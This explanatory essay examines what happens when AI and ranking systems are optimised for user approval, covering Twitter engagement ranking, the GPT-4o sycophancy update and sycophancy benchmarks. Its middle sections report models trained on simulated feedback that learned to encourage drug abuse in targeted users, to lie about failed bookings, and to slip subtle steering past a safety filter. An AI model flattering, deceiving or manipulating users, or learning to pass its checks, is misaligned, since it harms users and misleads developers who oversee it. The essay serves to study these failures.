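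In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet. Comparing the ranked tweets with the chronological ones helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom users follow.

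| What users reported | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

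If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological feed.

Engagement gives some useful information about what users want, because they liked the tweets it selected very slightly more overall. But they liked the political tweets it selected less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so the ranking succeeded by that measure. Economists often trust behaviour over survey answers, which can be careless or meant to please the researcher, but a person who stares at an insult for two minutes may sincerely wish she hadn't seen it.

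Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each user had judged as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but about as much towards the other side, apparently because people were happy to read attacks that weren't aimed at them.

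In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. This version did more than maximise stated preferences, because the researchers added a judgement about which tweets are good for public debate. Both simulations chose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so results might differ on a real platform with millions of posts.

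Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar conflict after Twitter became X. They collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition. They then compared these with the values users said they held. The average rank correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values the ranking promoted among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

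Replies may explain part of this. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, presumably because people also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would carry about two thirds of the total if every other engagement counted as one like. A user who argues with posts she hates would then get more of them. Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has tested this explanation causally, and their engagement records come from only 149 people.

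The ranking system has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A user who replies angrily to a post may want more posts like it or none, and the platform assumes an answer when it chooses how to weight replies.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

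OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the totals are

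honest: 8 − 3w

flattering: 6 + 3w

The honest reply scores higher than the alternative if w is below 1/3. At w = 0.3 it scores 7.1 to the alternative's 6.9, and at w = 0.4 it scores 6.8 to 7.2. Several adjustments that each look harmless could together raise w above 1/3.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI considers user feedback a likely cause of the flattery, but it can't establish how much of the flattery came from it.

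User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. The user trial was another measure of approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since called the release a mistake and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

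### Manipulation learned from simulated users

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had deliberately trained models on user approval for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the model and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then adjusted it towards the replies the users liked.

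| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Hearing that the booking worked | To lie, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The conversation after a pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks |
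| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. It's not surprising that a system rewarded for encouraging drug abuse learns to encourage it, and the researchers concede that the third situation is unrealistic. In their more important experiment, only 2% of the users in the first situation rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and to encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

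Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and 2 users in 100 want encouragement while the rest want sensible advice. Giving everyone sensible advice scores an average of 0.96, giving everyone encouragement scores −0.96, and giving each group what it wants scores 1. The targeted policy scores only 0.04 higher than sensible advice for everyone, so a developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the change. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users also scored about the same as it had before the training.

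The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking situation, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began subtly suggesting that the user might not want the trip. The filter missed these suggestions because each one looked acceptable on its own.

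The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Someone checking this model by asking for its goal could therefore get an admirable answer, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses its reply.

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are small and old by now, and the experiments involved no real users. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct, which supports the general mechanism. The experiments don't show how many real users reward harmful advice, or whether training on their feedback alongside other signals would produce the same targeting.

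### How flattering answers affect people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied real people's reactions to sycophantic AI. They first measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be in percentage points. If so, the models approved in about 87% of cases on general advice questions, where humans approved in 39% and the reported gap was 48. The rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

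They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was at fault. In 51% of cases, the models answered that the poster wasn't at fault. According to an earlier version of the study, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't at fault, so random answers would have scored about 50%. The models often disagreed with the forum, but without a matching set of posts by people judged blameless, we can't tell whether this was flattery or poor judgement. The comparison on advice questions is better evidence. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they don't cover models released since.

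Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects on users. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the difference approval made on scales from 1 to 7.

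| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither the label nor the warmth of the reply made a significant difference to these judgements.

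People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or honest. A developer who compared the two versions by user satisfaction would choose the one that left people less willing to apologise.

An important limitation of the live-chat experiment is that nobody established who was in the wrong in those real disputes. Some participants may have behaved well, and the chatbot that condemned their actions would have misled them. There was also no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The live chat is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict sways people, but weaker evidence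 that approval makes their judgement worse. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval worsens judgement, because in those the forum had judged the person to be at fault.

### Distinguishing flattery from deserved agreement

An AI that tells a user her plan is good may be right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, rating replies from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering) and treating any score above 5 as a sign of sycophancy. Deserved praise for an excellent plan would therefore look sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addresses this by recording whether each claim a user makes is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell when a claim needed correcting.

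Another approach is to hold the facts constant and change only what the user seems to believe. *Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering as a shift in support for a factual claim toward the user's apparent view, beyond what any new evidence she has given justifies. Suppose an AI sees the same spreadsheet twice. It gives the cost estimate an 80% chance of being right when the user sounds confident, and 30% when she sounds doubtful. If her tone is the only difference, the 50-point gap is pandering. If she had also attached a supplier's quote, some of the gap would be justified.

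A model also needs to accept correction when the user is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore separates regressive sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, in which it abandons a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user objects to every answer. If the model gives up 20 of its 80 correct answers and corrects 10 of its 20 wrong ones, its regressive rate is 25% and its progressive rate is 50%. A model that never changed its answers would score zero on both, but it would be a poor adviser because it would never correct its mistakes.

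Kindness also differs from sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reply as sycophantic only if the user reveals a belief or wish, the model moves towards it, and the reply becomes less accurate or omits a correction as a result. If the business owner is nervous about her loan application, the AI can call that understandable without being sycophantic, as long as it still mentions the error about costs.

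Scores also depend on how the tester asks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that a model's score changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something. It reports that researchers usually rely on automated graders that nobody has compared with human judgement. A fall in a model's flattery score from one year to the next is therefore meaningful only if the questions and the grader stayed the same. None of these tests would detect the covert sycophancy that Wang and colleagues found, in which a model avoids awkward questions.

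### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant shouldn't agree to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. The written policy therefore allows the user's interests to outweigh her momentary approval.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing rules for an AI's behaviour lets people identify and question the way it treats them. If the AI praises a plan that it has good reason to think is flawed, a checker can object that it has broken the published rule on pushing back. But the checker can't calculate an optimal action from that rule, because it doesn't specify how far ahead to look or how much weight to give a user's wishes against the user's interests. Under the rule, the assistant "may" push back, so silence might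 also comply.

The GPT-4o update is the clearest evidence that a written rule isn't enough to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI had discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec two months earlier, but it trained and released a sycophantic model because nothing in its release process tested whether the model followed that rule. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe presented tests of how well models follow the document. They call the Model Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, which implies that the models don't yet follow it fully. Tests like these can measure how far the models fall short, although a developer that writes both the rules and the tests may overlook the same problem in both.

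### What approval data is good for

Developers should not ignore what users like. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user can tell that an answer was confusing, missed the question or crashed her program, and a developer would struggle to find all of these failures any other way. In the table of compliments, too, the first step towards a higher rating made the user better off.

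Better measures of approval needn't drive users away either, so the measure that is easiest to collect isn't always the most profitable. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can help a platform keep its users. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which showing people fewer politically hostile posts on Twitter didn't reduce how often they liked and shared posts.

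The remedies that worked gave user approval less influence or added a separate source of judgement. OpenAI went back to a version trained without the new signal, and Williams and colleagues had some success with a second model that could reject what users had approved. But such a filter is also a proxy for good behaviour, and a model can learn to pass it, as happened in the booking experiment.

### Whether people's preferences change for good

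An AI can get a higher rating without changing what anybody wants. The approving chatbot may have pleased its users by satisfying a wish for reassurance that they already had. Cheng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the conversation, so they measured a change in people's judgement of one dispute, not whether people wanted more flattery a month later. Willingness to use a chatbot again also isn't the same as dependence on it, since people return to services that help them.

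Studies of social media have looked for longer-lasting effects, mostly on political attitudes, and have found little. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments in which people chose videos from different versions of YouTube's recommendations. The recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a field experiment in which researchers substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and concluded that these sources were not polarizing. Milli and colleagues also cite work by Guess and colleagues, who studied Facebook's and Instagram's ranking over two weeks to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political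 opponents.

These results count against the idea that a few weeks of an engagement-based feed transforms the average person's politics. They are less informative about chatbots, because adults have usually held their political loyalties for years but may have no settled view about how much criticism they want from an AI adviser. The YouTube researchers also point out that they didn't test long exposure or especially susceptible people.

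A study that measures only the average change in users' preferences can easily miss a large change in a small group. If an AI shifts the preferences of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average moves by 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level. The largest of Cheng and colleagues' experiments had 804 people in total.

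Experiments on individual users also miss changes that affect everyone. If an engagement ranking rewards angry posts, authors may learn to write more of them. People with a chronological feed would then read angrier posts too, so comparing the two groups would understate the ranking's effect.

Researchers could test whether a flattering AI changes what people want by randomly giving people a flattering or a candid assistant for several months, then letting everyone choose between the two. If those who had the flattering assistant chose it more often than the others did, the AI would have changed their preferences.
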